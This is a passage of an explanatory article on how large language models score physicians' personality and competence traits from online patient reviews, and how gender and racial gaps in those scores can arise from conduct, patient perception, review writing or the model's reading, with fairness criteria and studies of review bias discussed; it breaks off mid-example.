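# Demographic bias in trait scores that language models draw from written reviews

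## How a language model turns reviews into trait scores

In trait scoring from reviews, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads what people have written about someone and gives that person a number or grade, called a trait score, for a quality such as agreeableness or competence. The person a review is about is the target, and the person who wrote it is the reviewer. A doctor with thirty online reviews is one target with up to thirty reviewers. A patient who complains online about a long wait isn't trying to rate anyone's personality, so the model has to infer a rating from the complaint.

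The running example here is *Mapping Patient-Perceived Physician Traits from Nationwide Online Reviews with LLMs* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to score 226,999 US physicians on ten traits from 4.1 million reviews. Five of the traits are the Big Five, a widely used scheme that sorts personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, traces the scheme to two lines of research. Some psychologists studied the words that languages have for describing people. Others applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together, to personality questionnaires. Partly because the scheme has two origins, psychologists use different labels for the same factor. Neuroticism, for instance,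 is often reversed and called emotional stability.

Psychologists usually measure the Big Five by asking people about themselves, and earlier tests of language models compared the models' scores with such self-reports. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the last 200 Facebook status updates of each of 1,000 users, and compared the models' scores with the users' own answers to a 100-item questionnaire. The average correlation was .29, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is close to the correlation of about .30 between self-ratings and ratings by Facebook friends, who filled in a short questionnaire about 68 of the users.

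In that study, the writer was also the person being scored. In a review, a patient writes about a doctor, and the model has only the patient's account to go on. Luo and colleagues therefore describe their scores as patient perceptions rather than verified facts about physicians.

### Collecting and joining the reviews

The physician study reuses reviews from an earlier project on how recent online ratings are. CHIDS-UMD's *PhysicianReview*, the public code repository of a University of Maryland research center, documents how the team gathered them. They started with a federal directory of 1,141,176 physicians, which is probably the "one million" that Luo and colleagues give as their initial pool. They searched Google for each physician by name, city, state and specialty, kept the links on the first two pages of results, and downloaded the reviews from the main rating sites. They left out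 ZocDoc, a large site, because more than half of its reviews lacked an exact date, which a study of recency needs. The need is less obvious in a study of personality, but the later work kept the same four sites: Healthgrades, Vitals, RateMDs and Yelp. Vitals alone supplied about seven in ten of the reviews, according to the repository's counts.

The resulting collection held 8,693,563 reviews of 587,562 physicians as of August 1, 2021. Luo and colleagues kept only physicians with 5 to 100 reviews, so that each had enough text to support a judgment and a few doctors with very many reviews would not skew the results. Fewer than two in five physicians remained, with an average of about 18 reviews each. The researchers removed duplicates, non-English text and personally identifiable information, but otherwise left the patients' wording unchanged.

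There are two obvious ways to go on from here. One could score every review separately and average the results, which the study calls a bottom-up approach. Luo and colleagues instead joined all the reviews of one physician into a single document and had the model grade the whole thing at once. In their notation,

T<sub>i</sub> = f(R<sub>i</sub>, Θ),

where R<sub>i</sub> is the full set of reviews for physician i, Θ stands for the model's parameters and the prompt (the written instructions that the model receives), f is the extraction step, and T<sub>i</sub> is the list of trait scores that comes out. The attraction is that the model can set a furious review beside nine contented ones and form an overall impression. The cost is that nobody fixes the weight of each review in advance. In an average of separate scores, one furious review out of ten counts for a tenth. In a joined document it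 counts for whatever the model makes of it.

The model receives the joined document and the physician's name. The name identifies which person to score, since reviews often also mention nurses, receptionists and rival doctors.

### Two prompts, ten grades

Each physician's document goes through two prompts. The first assigns the model the role of an expert psychologist and lists the Big Five traits. Luo and colleagues describe this prompt as containing detailed trait definitions, but the version they print has only the five names, so the model would have to rely on its training for the meaning of "openness". The second prompt assigns the model the role of an expert analyst of patient perceptions and covers five judgments that patients commonly make about doctors. It includes full definitions, sample remarks for a high and a low grade, and notes on how similar traits differ. For example, perceived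 clinical competence concerns how capable the doctor seems, while sensitivity to clinical outcomes concerns how much the doctor seems to care whether the treatment worked.

For each trait, the model must choose one of five grades, from Low to High, or "No Evidence". It must also write two or three sentences of evidence, quoting or paraphrasing the reviews. It then rates consistency, which is how steadily the trait shows up across reviews, and sufficiency, which is whether the reviews contain enough material to support the grade. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, at or near zero so that the same document should produce nearly the same grades each time.

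Suppose that one of the reviews of a Dr. Hale runs as follows. The doctor, the review and the grades are all invented.

> I waited forty minutes, but Dr. Hale went through my scan with me line by line, caught a dosage mistake the last clinic had missed, and rang two days later to see how I was doing. Dr. Hale was pretty short with the receptionist, though.

A plausible set of grades, if this were the only review that bore on the traits, would be:

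| Trait | What it is meant to capture | Grade | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, receptiveness to new ideas | No Evidence | no number |
| Conscientiousness | Organization, reliability, attention to detail | High | 1 |
| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, enthusiasm | No Evidence | no number |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, cooperativeness, empathy | Moderate | 0.5 |
| Neuroticism | Emotional instability and reactivity | Low to Moderate | 0.75, as emotional stability |
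| Interpersonal qualities and communication | Tone, clarity, listening | Moderate to High | 0.75 |
| Perceived clinical competence | The patient's impression of medical skill | High | 1 |
| Sensitivity to patient satisfaction | Attention to comfort and preferences | Moderate to High | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity to clinical outcomes | Concern for recovery and long-term health | High | 1 |
| Social trust signals | Recommendations, reputation, family loyalty | No Evidence, or Low | no number, or 0 |

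The model would cite the dosage mistake as evidence for the conscientiousness grade and the phone call as evidence for the outcomes grade. It should rate consistency as low, since only one patient reports any of this. The five grades become the numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model grades neuroticism, but the results use emotional stability, so a low neuroticism grade becomes a high emotional stability score.

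Dr. Hale's review, in the last row, fits two different ratings. The prompt defines a doctor as low on social trust signals when nobody mentions trust or recommends them, but its general instructions say to mark any trait that nobody mentions as "No Evidence". A low rating becomes a zero and "No Evidence" gives no number, so the two affect an average very differently.

Missing grades are common. Luo and colleagues needed all five Big Five scores to sort physicians into personality types, so they could use only 92,534 of the 226,999 physicians, or about 41%.

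The study also prints real reviews next to the grades they led to, and some of the grades fit the trait definitions only loosely. The examples of low openness include complaints about a $500 bill for a five-minute visit and a "billing nightmare", neither of which has much to do with curiosity. The examples of high sensitivity to clinical outcomes are mostly happy accounts of knee and hip replacements that say little about whether the surgeon showed concern afterwards. One review that calls a neurologist thorough and knowledgeable is listed under "No Evidence" for conscientiousness. These few examples can't show how often this happens across 227,000 physicians, but they make it plausible that general praise or blame affects the grades for particular traits.

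### Checking the grades

To judge the quality of a model's trait scores, researchers can compare them with reference scores, which trained human readers give the same text. Reference scores are slow and expensive to produce, so Luo and colleagues used them for a small sample and a second language model for a larger one.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to judge the competing extraction models on a random sample of 1,200 physicians. For each physician and trait, the judge first graded the trait from the reviews alone. It then rated each extraction model's output from 0 to 10 on five aspects of quality: the quality of the cited evidence (25% of the total), the specificity of that evidence (15%), and clear reasoning, a correct understanding of the trait and an accurate conclusion (20% each). Finally, it combined its own initial assessment with the models' answers into a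 consensus grade. The extraction system could run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model from the same family as the judge, for the full run.

Human assessors with psychological training then graded 300 of the 1,200 profiles using the same three steps. They recorded their grades before seeing any model's output. This order matters because a reader who has already seen "High" tends to find reasons for it. Correlations between human and model grades ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 across the traits.

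That is strong agreement for judgments of this kind, but Luo and colleagues are inconsistent about what they compared. They present the range as agreement between the assessors and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they describe the judge, but elsewhere as agreement between humans and language models in general. If the first description is right, the link between the human readers and the scores of the 226,999 physicians is indirect, because the assessors agree with Pro and Pro rated Flash. They also call the same range a correlation in some places and Cohen's kappa in another. Kappa measures how often two graders choose the same grade, beyond what chance would produce. A correlation measures whether their grades rise and fall together, and it can be perfect even when one grader always marks a step lower than the other. The methods section uses "correlation" throughout for this result, so the range is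 more likely a correlation.

Luo and colleagues also compared the trait scores with the star ratings that patients gave. All ten traits rose with satisfaction, with correlations from 0.41 for extraversion to 0.81 for sensitivity to patient satisfaction, and the researchers take this as external validation. The validation is weaker than the correlations make it look, because the stars and the text come from the same rating sites and largely from the same patients. A model that picked up only how pleased people were would also do well on this test. When the researchers grouped physicians into personality types, a third (33.8%) fell into a group with high scores on everything and 22.6% into a group with low scores on nearly everything. One would expect roughly this pattern if overall satisfaction drove many of the grades, but also if some doctors really are better than others all round, and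 the star ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

### Who might use the scores

Luo and colleagues suggest using trait scores, mainly in hospitals and health systems, to measure quality of care, to give physicians feedback for professional development, and perhaps to match patients with doctors whose personalities suit them. They also imagine linking the scores to electronic health records to allow real-time monitoring.

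Patients are the other likely audience. In a survey of 2,256 older adults reported by I.M. Matters (2021), a publication for internists, 42.9% had looked up a physician's ratings or reviews online. Some people now ask a chatbot instead. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had seven language models, most of them small, choose repeatedly among five fictitious family doctors. Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 stars increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points, more than any other attribute did. The profiles contained no trait scores, but an assistant that relies this heavily on one number based on patient feedback would probably also use the ten trait scores if it had them.

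Outside medicine, researchers have built similar tools for students' comments on their teachers, and some set much stricter limits on how the output should be used. *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol* (2026) covers models that sort such comments, including public reviews from RateMyProfessor. The paper intends the output to help universities get through feedback that nobody would otherwise read, and it rules out using the output as ground truth for personnel decisions. It also states that no equity audit was run.

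Luo and colleagues found that male physicians score higher than female physicians on all ten traits. They acknowledge that automated scoring may perpetuate biases from the model's training data or from the way patients write reviews. They respond that "our validation framework demonstrates reliability across demographic groups", but add that anyone who uses such tools in clinical practice will need to keep monitoring them for bias.

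## What bias in a trait score means

The gap in scores that Luo and colleagues found between male and female physicians could have arisen when the doctors acted, when patients formed opinions of what they did, when some of those patients wrote their opinions down, or when a model read the reviews. The remedy depends on the stage. Prejudice among patients and bias in the model call for different remedies, even if they produce the same gap.

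### From conduct to score

A trait score depends first on how the person being reviewed behaved. If the women in a sample of doctors explained treatments more clearly than the men, accurate scores would differ by gender too. That difference could come from their specialties rather than their character, because some specialties leave more time for each patient and men and women enter them in different proportions.

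Next, reviewers may perceive the same conduct differently in different doctors. Two doctors may interrupt a rambling patient with the same words, yet one seems efficient and the other cold. If women seem cold more often, patients perceive male and female doctors differently even though the doctors behave the same way.

Bias can also enter when patients write reviews. Most patients never post one, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose two doctors each have 100 patients, of whom 80 are pleased and 20 are displeased. One in ten of the pleased patients writes a review, so each doctor gets eight good reviews. If one in ten of the first doctor's displeased patients writes a review, and one in five of the second doctor's does, the first gets two bad reviews and the second gets four. A third of the second doctor's reviews are then negative, compared with a fifth of the first's, although their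 patients' opinions are the same. Reviewers also choose what to mention. A patient who thinks a doctor is both kind and skilled may write only about the kindness, so the review contains no evidence of skill.

Last, the model reads the text. It may score the same words lower when the doctor has a woman's name, or it may misread phrases that reviewers use mostly about women.

Luo and colleagues think their gap arises at the perception stage, from "patient perception biases rather than actual performance differences". They see support for this in the gap being wider for clinical competence than for personality traits. They also mention who writes reviews as an alternative explanation. But the study has no independent measure of what the doctors did, so it can't rule out a difference in conduct. A model that associated medical skill with male names would also produce a wider gap for competence,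 even if the patients were unbiased.

### Separating the model's share of the gap

Reference scores from human readers make it possible to separate the model's reading from everything before it. The difference between two groups' average reference scores is the text gap. It contains whatever happened in conduct, perception and writing. The difference between their average model scores is the model gap. For each target, the model's error is the model score minus the reference score, and the difference between the groups' average errors is the extraction bias. With S for average model score, R for average reference score, E for average error, and M and W for men and women:

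S<sub>M</sub> − S<sub>W</sub> = (R<sub>M</sub> − R<sub>W</sub>) + (E<sub>M</sub> − E<sub>W</sub>)

model gap = text gap + extraction bias

Each group's average model score is its average reference score plus its average error, so the identity holds for any model and any human readers, as long as both sets of scores cover the same targets. Ensuring that they do takes some care when a model can answer "No Evidence".

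Extraction bias is an error that differs between groups, so it distorts comparisons between them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of height on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by larger amounts, so the profiles exaggerate the average difference between them. If everyone added two centimeters, that difference would still be correct.

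In an invented example, male and female doctors behave equally well, and a perfect measure of their conduct would average 0.70 for both. Human readers score the reviews at 0.68 on average for women and 0.70 for men, so the text gap is 0.02. The model's scores average 0.65 for women and 0.70 for men. Measured against the human scores, its average error is −0.03 for women and zero for men, so the extraction bias is 0.03. The model gap is 0.05. Two-fifths of it was already in the reviews, and the model added the rest.

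With the same reviews, other models could do other things:

| Outcome | Model gap compared with text gap | Women | Men | Model gap | Extraction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Equal | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Amplification | Same direction, larger | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Attenuation | Same direction but smaller, or zero | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Reversal | Opposite direction | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

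The model in the last row has a larger extraction bias than the amplifying model, but a smaller gap between its scores for men and women. Someone who compared the two models by their gaps alone would pick the one that distorts the reviews more. If the text gap is zero, none of the four terms applies, and any model gap comes entirely from the model.

The extraction bias, in points on the trait scale, is a better summary than the ratio of model gap to text gap, which breaks down when the text gap is close to zero. The ratio is easy to grasp ("the model makes the gap 2.5 times as large"), but it can mislead. Suppose the text gap is 0.001 and the model gap is 0.005. The ratio is now 5, twice that in the worked example, but the model has added only 0.004, compared with 0.03 in that example. If the text gap were −0.001 instead, the ratio would be −5, and with a text gap of zero it would be undefined.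 Text gaps in real reviews may well be small, and researchers have to estimate them from samples, so a small sampling error can greatly change the ratio or even flip its sign.

Earlier work on amplification also uses differences. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of image recognition, compared the gender bias in a model's training data with the bias in its predictions for new images. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) criticized that measure, partly because it didn't account for how common each group was, and proposed a replacement. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) adopted the replacement and explained how to read its values. A negative value means that the model dampens the bias in the data. Zero means that the model doesn't amplify that bias, though its predictions may still be biased. The baseline in these studies is the labels in the model's training data.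 A general-purpose language model hasn't learned to grade traits from labeled physician reviews, so the natural baseline for its trait scores is a human reading of the same text.

### Conduct or perception

Now suppose the model returns 0.70 for both groups. These scores match the doctors' conduct, but human readers put the perception expressed in the reviews at 0.68 for women, so the extraction bias is −0.02. Is this model biased?

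That depends on the construct, which is what the score should measure. A hospital that wants to reward good conduct would welcome this model, but the model would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether patients underrate women, because it removes the evidence.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to biased software come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement. One example is the software that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. It is meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many versions predict costs instead. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. A model like this could predict costs perfectly and still miss the patients with the greatest needs. Similarly, a model's trait scores could capture exactly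 what patients think of their doctors and still be wrong if a hospital treated them as a record of what the doctors did.

Luo and colleagues say that they measure perception, but they also write that their method captures "clinically meaningful dimensions of physician behavior". Some of the uses they suggest, such as measuring the quality of care, make much more sense if the scores describe conduct.

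Nobody has directly measured the conduct of 226,999 physicians, so anyone who chooses conduct as the construct must assume how it relates to the reviews. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two opposite assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect the construct faithfully, so a lower reference score for women would mean slightly worse conduct. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in the construct, so a gap in the measurements comes from biased measurement. Friedler and colleagues argue that virtually every method for making algorithms fair relies on some such assumption, usually without stating it.

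Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use the same two assumptions to define "disparity amplification", an output gap larger than the gap in the construct. Amplification as defined above uses the text gap as the baseline instead. In the worked example the conduct gap is zero, so even a model that merely transmits the text gap of 0.02 shows disparity amplification if conduct is the construct. Yeom and Tschantz also allow for the case where only part of the observed gap is real. Their definitions compare whole distributions, but averages illustrate the idea: if half of the text gap reflected conduct, a model gap of up to 0.01 would be justified. This case is probably closer to most real situations than either extreme, but the definition is hard to apply to it because we can't tell from the reviews how large the real part is.

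### Four criteria of fairness

People who agree on the construct can still disagree about what fair scores would look like. Four criteria are relevant to trait scores:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equal average scores | The model gap is zero |
| Equal average error | The extraction bias is zero |
| Equal scores at the same reference score | Among targets with the same reference score, both groups have the same average model score |
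| No change under a counterfactual swap | The score stays the same when only an identity cue in the text, such as a name or pronoun, changes |

A model can't give two groups both equal average scores and equal average error unless the text gap is zero. By the identity, if the model gap is zero, the extraction bias must be the text gap with its sign reversed, and if the extraction bias is zero, the model gap must equal the text gap. In the worked example, with men at 0.70, women would need an average of 0.70 for equal scores and 0.68 for equal error. The conflict comes from the reviews, so a better model wouldn't remove it.

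The argument for equal average scores is most convincing when the trait score is meant to measure conduct and there is good reason to think that the groups behave alike. A perfectly accurate model would then give both groups the same results, as Yeom and Tschantz prove. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a version of this criterion well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. Equal averages are also easy to check because no reference scores are needed. But a useless model that gave every doctor 0.70 would pass, and where the groups do differ, requiring equal averages makes the scores less accurate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call such equality "neither feasible nor desirable" for many kinds of risk assessment.

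Equal average error suits a score that is meant to measure perception, and it isolates the bias that the model adds. A developer can reasonably be held responsible for extraction bias, but hardly for patients' opinions. The criterion is also close to established practice in educational testing. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) recommend comparing average human and machine scores in each subgroup of test takers.

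Good overall agreement between model and humans does not replace this comparison. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that errors in a model's labels can bias later analyses even when agreement is high. In the worked example, several of the physician scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.35. Lowering every woman's score by 0.03 would barely change the correlation with human readers, but it would create a gap of about 0.09 in Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation). The gaps between men and women in the physician study run from 0.03 to 0.18, so an extraction bias too small to notice in the correlations could account for a good part of them.

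Equal average error can miss bias because it relies on the human readers' scores. If the readers and the model share a prejudice against women, both will mark women down, the average errors for women and men will be equal, and the model will pass. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) recommends comparing human and machine essay scores by subgroup, but cautions against treating the human scores as a gold standard. Casabianca and colleagues advise test developers to check the human ratings for fairness as well.

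A model can give men and women the same score at each reference score and still have different average errors for the two groups. Suppose a model moves every score halfway towards 0.5, whether the doctor is a man or a woman. The average for women falls from 0.68 to 0.59 and the average for men from 0.70 to 0.60, so the average errors are −0.09 and −0.10. The extraction bias is −0.01, simply because the men's average started further from 0.5. Equal average errors can also hide differences between men and women with the same reference score. A model might overrate women with poor reviews and underrate women with good ones by the same amount, so that the errors cancel in the average even though most women get the wrong score. The argument for comparing targets with the same reference score is that it detects the second problem and doesn't count the first as bias.

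### Why the criteria can't all hold

A hospital administrator who looks at a trait score has no reference score to compare it with, and so may care more about whether a score of 0.75 means the same thing for a man as for a woman. Researchers call this property calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for scores that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, calibration is usually incompatible with the previous criterion. Such scores can't be calibrated in both groups and also have equal averages among people with the same true outcome, unless prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

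Chouldechova derives a closely related result for COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to prove correct for both groups. Both statements were true, and the following equation explains why:

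FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR is the share of defendants who don't reoffend but are rated as high risk. In the data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that for both groups 60% of high-risk ratings were correct and the tool missed 40% of reoffenders. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

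A hospital turns trait scores into something like yes-or-no predictions if it sends every doctor below a certain score for retraining. Suppose a larger share of women than men have reference scores below the cutoff. If the model's flags are right equally often for both groups, and it misses the same share of low scorers in both, it must wrongly flag a larger share of the remaining women than of the remaining men.

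Language testing researchers have met the same difficulty. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) studied how test takers' native languages affect automated English proficiency scores in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*. They concluded that total fairness may be impossible and that different definitions of fairness may need different solutions. Jacobs and Wallach go further and describe the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about values that looks like one about mathematics. They think people should argue openly about which errors matter most, because the equations are hard for those affected by the scores to follow.

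### What a swap can and can't catch

A counterfactual swap avoids much of this trouble because it needs neither reference scores nor an assumption about how the groups behave. The evaluator changes "she" to "he" throughout Dr. Hale's reviews, leaves everything else alone, and scores them again. If the score changes by more than it would between two runs on the same text, the model has responded to the identity cue. The test is based on individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

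Passing the test proves much less. The text gap remains, and some of the extraction bias may remain too. Suppose reviewers tend to call skilled women "lovely" and skilled men "brilliant", and the model gives "lovely" less weight as evidence of skill than human readers do. Changing the pronoun leaves "lovely" in place, so the model passes but still underrates women.

It is also debatable whether two reviews that differ only in a pronoun deserve the same score. Jacobs and Wallach point out that similarity is a contested construct. If the score is meant to measure perception, the swap test is reasonable, because the same words normally express the same opinion. If it is meant to measure conduct, and patients judge women more harshly, a lukewarm review of a woman may describe better work than the same review of a man. The model would then have to raise the woman's score because she is a woman.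 The model that returned 0.70 for both groups could have reached that result this way, in which case it would fail the swap test. It would also overrate every woman whose patients had judged her fairly.

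## Group differences already present in reviews

Patients write about male and female doctors differently, so a model could score the two groups differently even if it read every review exactly as a trained person would. In *Physician Gender and Patient Perceptions of Interpersonal and Technical Skills*, Madanay, Bundorf and Ubel (2025) studied 345,053 reviews of 167,150 US physicians on Healthgrades, one of the four sites whose reviews Luo and colleagues used for their trait scores. About a fifth of the physicians were surgeons, and the rest worked in primary care.

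### What patients praise and criticize

Four people read 2,000 of the reviews and recorded whether each patient commented on the doctor's interpersonal manner (attitude, behavior, communication) or technical competence (expertise, treatment, results), and whether each comment was positive or negative. The researchers then used most of these reviews to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, to make the same judgments. It was right about 90% of the time on 200 reviews they held back, and they used it to classify the full set.

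The odds that a review criticized the doctor's manner were 1.22 times as high for female doctors as for male doctors. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of reviews of men contained such criticism, about 23% of reviews of women would. The odds ratio was 1.09 for criticism of competence and 0.97 for praise of competence. The ratios are adjusted for the doctor's age and state, whether the doctor was a surgeon, and the year and length of the review.

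In reviews of surgeons, by contrast, patients were more likely to praise a woman's manner than a man's (odds ratio 1.30). Madanay and colleagues suggest that people expect both women and primary care doctors to be warm, so a female primary care doctor who seems cold falls short of both expectations. They suggest that a warm female surgeon, on the other hand, stands out in a field dominated by men. That would explain both results, but the study didn't measure what patients expected.

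The researchers also compared the stars that men and women received when their reviews contained the same kind of comment. The table gives women's odds of a high rating (four or five stars) relative to men's:

| Comment in the review | Primary care doctors | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for manner | 1.01 (no clear difference) | 1.09 (no clear difference) |
| Praise for competence | 0.82 | 1.06 (no clear difference) |
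| Criticism of manner | 0.62 | 0.91 (no clear difference) |
| Criticism of competence | 0.60 | 0.67 |

If 10% of criticized male primary care doctors still got a high rating, only about 6% of criticized female doctors would. This gap may reflect a double standard, but the classifier recorded only whether a review contained criticism, not how severe it was. "A little brusque" and "screamed at my mother" both count as negative comments on manner, so women could also have received lower ratings because their critics described worse experiences.

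The difference matters for trait scores because Luo and colleagues' model is given the review text but not the star ratings. Patients' prejudice will therefore affect the trait scores if they describe women's faults in harsher words, but not if they only give women fewer stars for the same complaint.

Except for those from the 2,000 hand-coded reviews, a model extracted these figures from the text, so they measure gaps in the model's output and may include some extraction bias. A slight imbalance between the model's errors for men and women could produce an odds ratio as close to 1 as 1.09 or 0.97, but it would less easily explain the ratio of 1.22.

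### Other sites, other gaps

The widest gender gap comes from a study that didn't take specialty into account. Dunivin, Zadunayski and colleagues (2020), in *Gender, Soft Skills, and Patient Experience in Online Physician Reviews*, collected 154,305 Google reviews and inferred the gender of doctors and reviewers from their names. Among reviews where they could identify both, 38% of those about female doctors were negative (one or two stars), compared with 24% of those about male doctors, which is about twice the odds. Words such as "rude" or "condescending" appeared in 30% of the negative reviews of female doctors and 22% of those of male doctors. These last two percentages are rough, because the researchers used a simple word list that missed more than half of the disrespect human readers saw in a test sample.

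Gaps also appear when researchers adjust for specialty, but they are smaller. Saifee, Hudnall and Raja (2022), in *Physician Gender, Patient Risk, and Web-Based Reviews*, matched the RateMDs ratings of 1,093 Alabama doctors with Medicare data on how ill their patients were. After adjusting for specialty, year, patient risk and the main topics of the reviews, they found that women's overall ratings were lower by 0.16 stars in the main results table, or 0.19 in the abstract. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.43, so a gap of 0.16 stars is a Cohen's d of about 0.11. Saifee and colleagues also describe an earlier German study, by Emmert and Meier, in which women did slightly better than men, and suggest cultural differences and the larger number of female reviewers in Germany as possible reasons.

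To get an outside measure of doctors' quality, Barnett, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues (2022) linked 403,470 RateMDs reviews to state medical board records in *Understanding Gender Biases and Differences in Web-Based Reviews of Sanctioned Physicians*. The boards sanction doctors for malpractice, fraud, abuse and other misconduct. The researchers kept only reviews from before the sanction, so that news of it couldn't influence reviewers. Among internists, the words most typical of reviews of sanctioned women included "unprofessional" and "wait", while those for sanctioned men included "gentle", "skill" and "thank".

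Barnett and colleagues conclude that women doctors' reputations suffer much more than men's when they provide poor care, but the star ratings hardly support this. Sanctioned women averaged 0.40 stars less than other women, and sanctioned men 0.37 less than other men. The sample also included only 250 sanctioned women across all specialties, with about three reviews per doctor, so a few unusual cases could affect which words look typical. Still, the text and the stars can differ, as they seem to in the Healthgrades study, and a trait-scoring model would pick up the harsher wording.

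*Examining the Role of Physician Characteristics* (Sehgal, 2024) compared the ratings of 1,455 primary care doctors on Zocdoc, a booking site, and found no significant difference between men and women. Zocdoc accepts reviews only from patients who attended an appointment, and emails them afterwards to request one. Men's odds of being rated above the bottom quarter were 1.38 times women's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.97, so the data are compatible with no gap or with a substantial one in men's favor. The median rating was 4.82 out of 5, which leaves little room for differences to show.

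Evidence from medical education also includes a null result. Liu, Dubosh and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations*, examined 3,162 assessments of medical students by their supervisors, each with a short comment and an overall score. They removed names and pronouns from the comments and trained a language model to predict the score from the remaining text. If supervisors described women less favorably than men for work of the same standard, women's actual scores should have been higher than their comments would predict. The researchers found no such difference.

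This test is limited because the comments were a poor guide to the scores. The model predicted the right score only 46% of the time, and human readers about 51%. The test also could not detect a supervisor who underrated women in both the comment and the score. The wording did clearly differ in one way, with words about families and children appearing in 18% of comments on women and 8% of comments on men, partly in remarks about how students dealt with patients' relatives. Patients and supervisors can thus write about different things for men and women without writing more negatively about either.

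### Race and place of training

There is less evidence on race, partly because review sites seldom list a doctor's race. Sehgal used facial analysis software to infer race from profile photographs and found no significant differences in ratings. The abstract reports higher ratings for Asian doctors, but the results table shows no clear difference, with an odds ratio of 1.14 and an interval from 0.82 to 1.59. The estimate for Black doctors is even less precise because the sample included only 107 Black doctors.

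Where doctors trained made a larger difference. Graduates of South Asian medical schools had about a third (0.32) of the odds of US and Canadian graduates of being rated above the bottom quarter. Patients can't easily see where a doctor went to school, but they may notice an accent. They may also have trouble understanding it, so this gap doesn't establish prejudice either. It does suggest that comparing doctors by race alone could miss differences connected with national origin.

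Sehgal cites a study of a telemedicine service in which patients were more often dissatisfied with Black and Asian doctors than with white ones. Chan (2023), in *Discrimination Against Doctors*, ran an experiment on how patients choose doctors, not how they review them. People shopping for a colonoscopy evaluated hypothetical doctors whose race, gender, price and distance varied at random. They knew their answers would determine which real doctors the platform offered them, so they had a reason to answer honestly. They were willing to pay about $270 less for a Black doctor and $185 less for an Asian doctor than for a white one, when the average price was $2,122.

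When Chan added information about each doctor's quality, these penalties shrank by about 90%. Trait scores could provide such information, which might help Black and Asian doctors unless the scores understate how good those doctors are.

### The gender gap in the physician trait scores

Luo and colleagues found that men scored higher than women on all ten traits. The gaps, in Cohen's d, were smallest for agreeableness (0.029) and extraversion (0.045), and largest for social trust signals (0.151), sensitivity to clinical outcomes (0.164) and perceived clinical competence (0.177). All ten gaps are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 55% of the time on competence and about 51% of the time on agreeableness.

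Luo and colleagues call the consistency of the pattern striking, but it is less so because most of the trait scores rise and fall together. The scores for interpersonal qualities and sensitivity to patient satisfaction, for example, have a correlation of 0.93. If men's reviews were slightly more favorable overall, for any reason, men would probably get more favorable scores on most or all of the traits.

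The researchers believe the gap reflects biased patients, and they cite Madanay and colleagues as evidence that patients undervalue female doctors. But Madanay and colleagues write that they can't tell whether the differences they found come from the care, from patients' expectations or from how sensitive patients are to a doctor's manner.

The gap shows patient bias only if the men and women work in comparable jobs and treat their patients equally well, and if the reviews represent both groups' patients equally well. Luo and colleagues also argue from the size of the gaps, assuming that prejudice best explains why the gap is wider for competence than for personality.

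### Do the men and women do comparable jobs?

Luo and colleagues write that men score higher "despite similar objective qualifications", but they don't measure qualifications, and they don't adjust their comparison of men with women for specialty. Scores vary widely by specialty. Diagnostic radiologists average 0.896 for perceived competence, compared with 0.712 for all physicians. Surgeons average 0.741 for interpersonal qualities, compared with 0.631 for all physicians. Psychiatrists and emergency doctors score low on several traits.

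Men and women are unevenly spread across these fields. In the Healthgrades sample, 29.8% of the men and 7.1% of the women were surgeons. Suppose that surgeons average 0.74 on some trait and primary care doctors 0.63, a difference of 0.11, and that within each field men and women score exactly the same. The averages are then:

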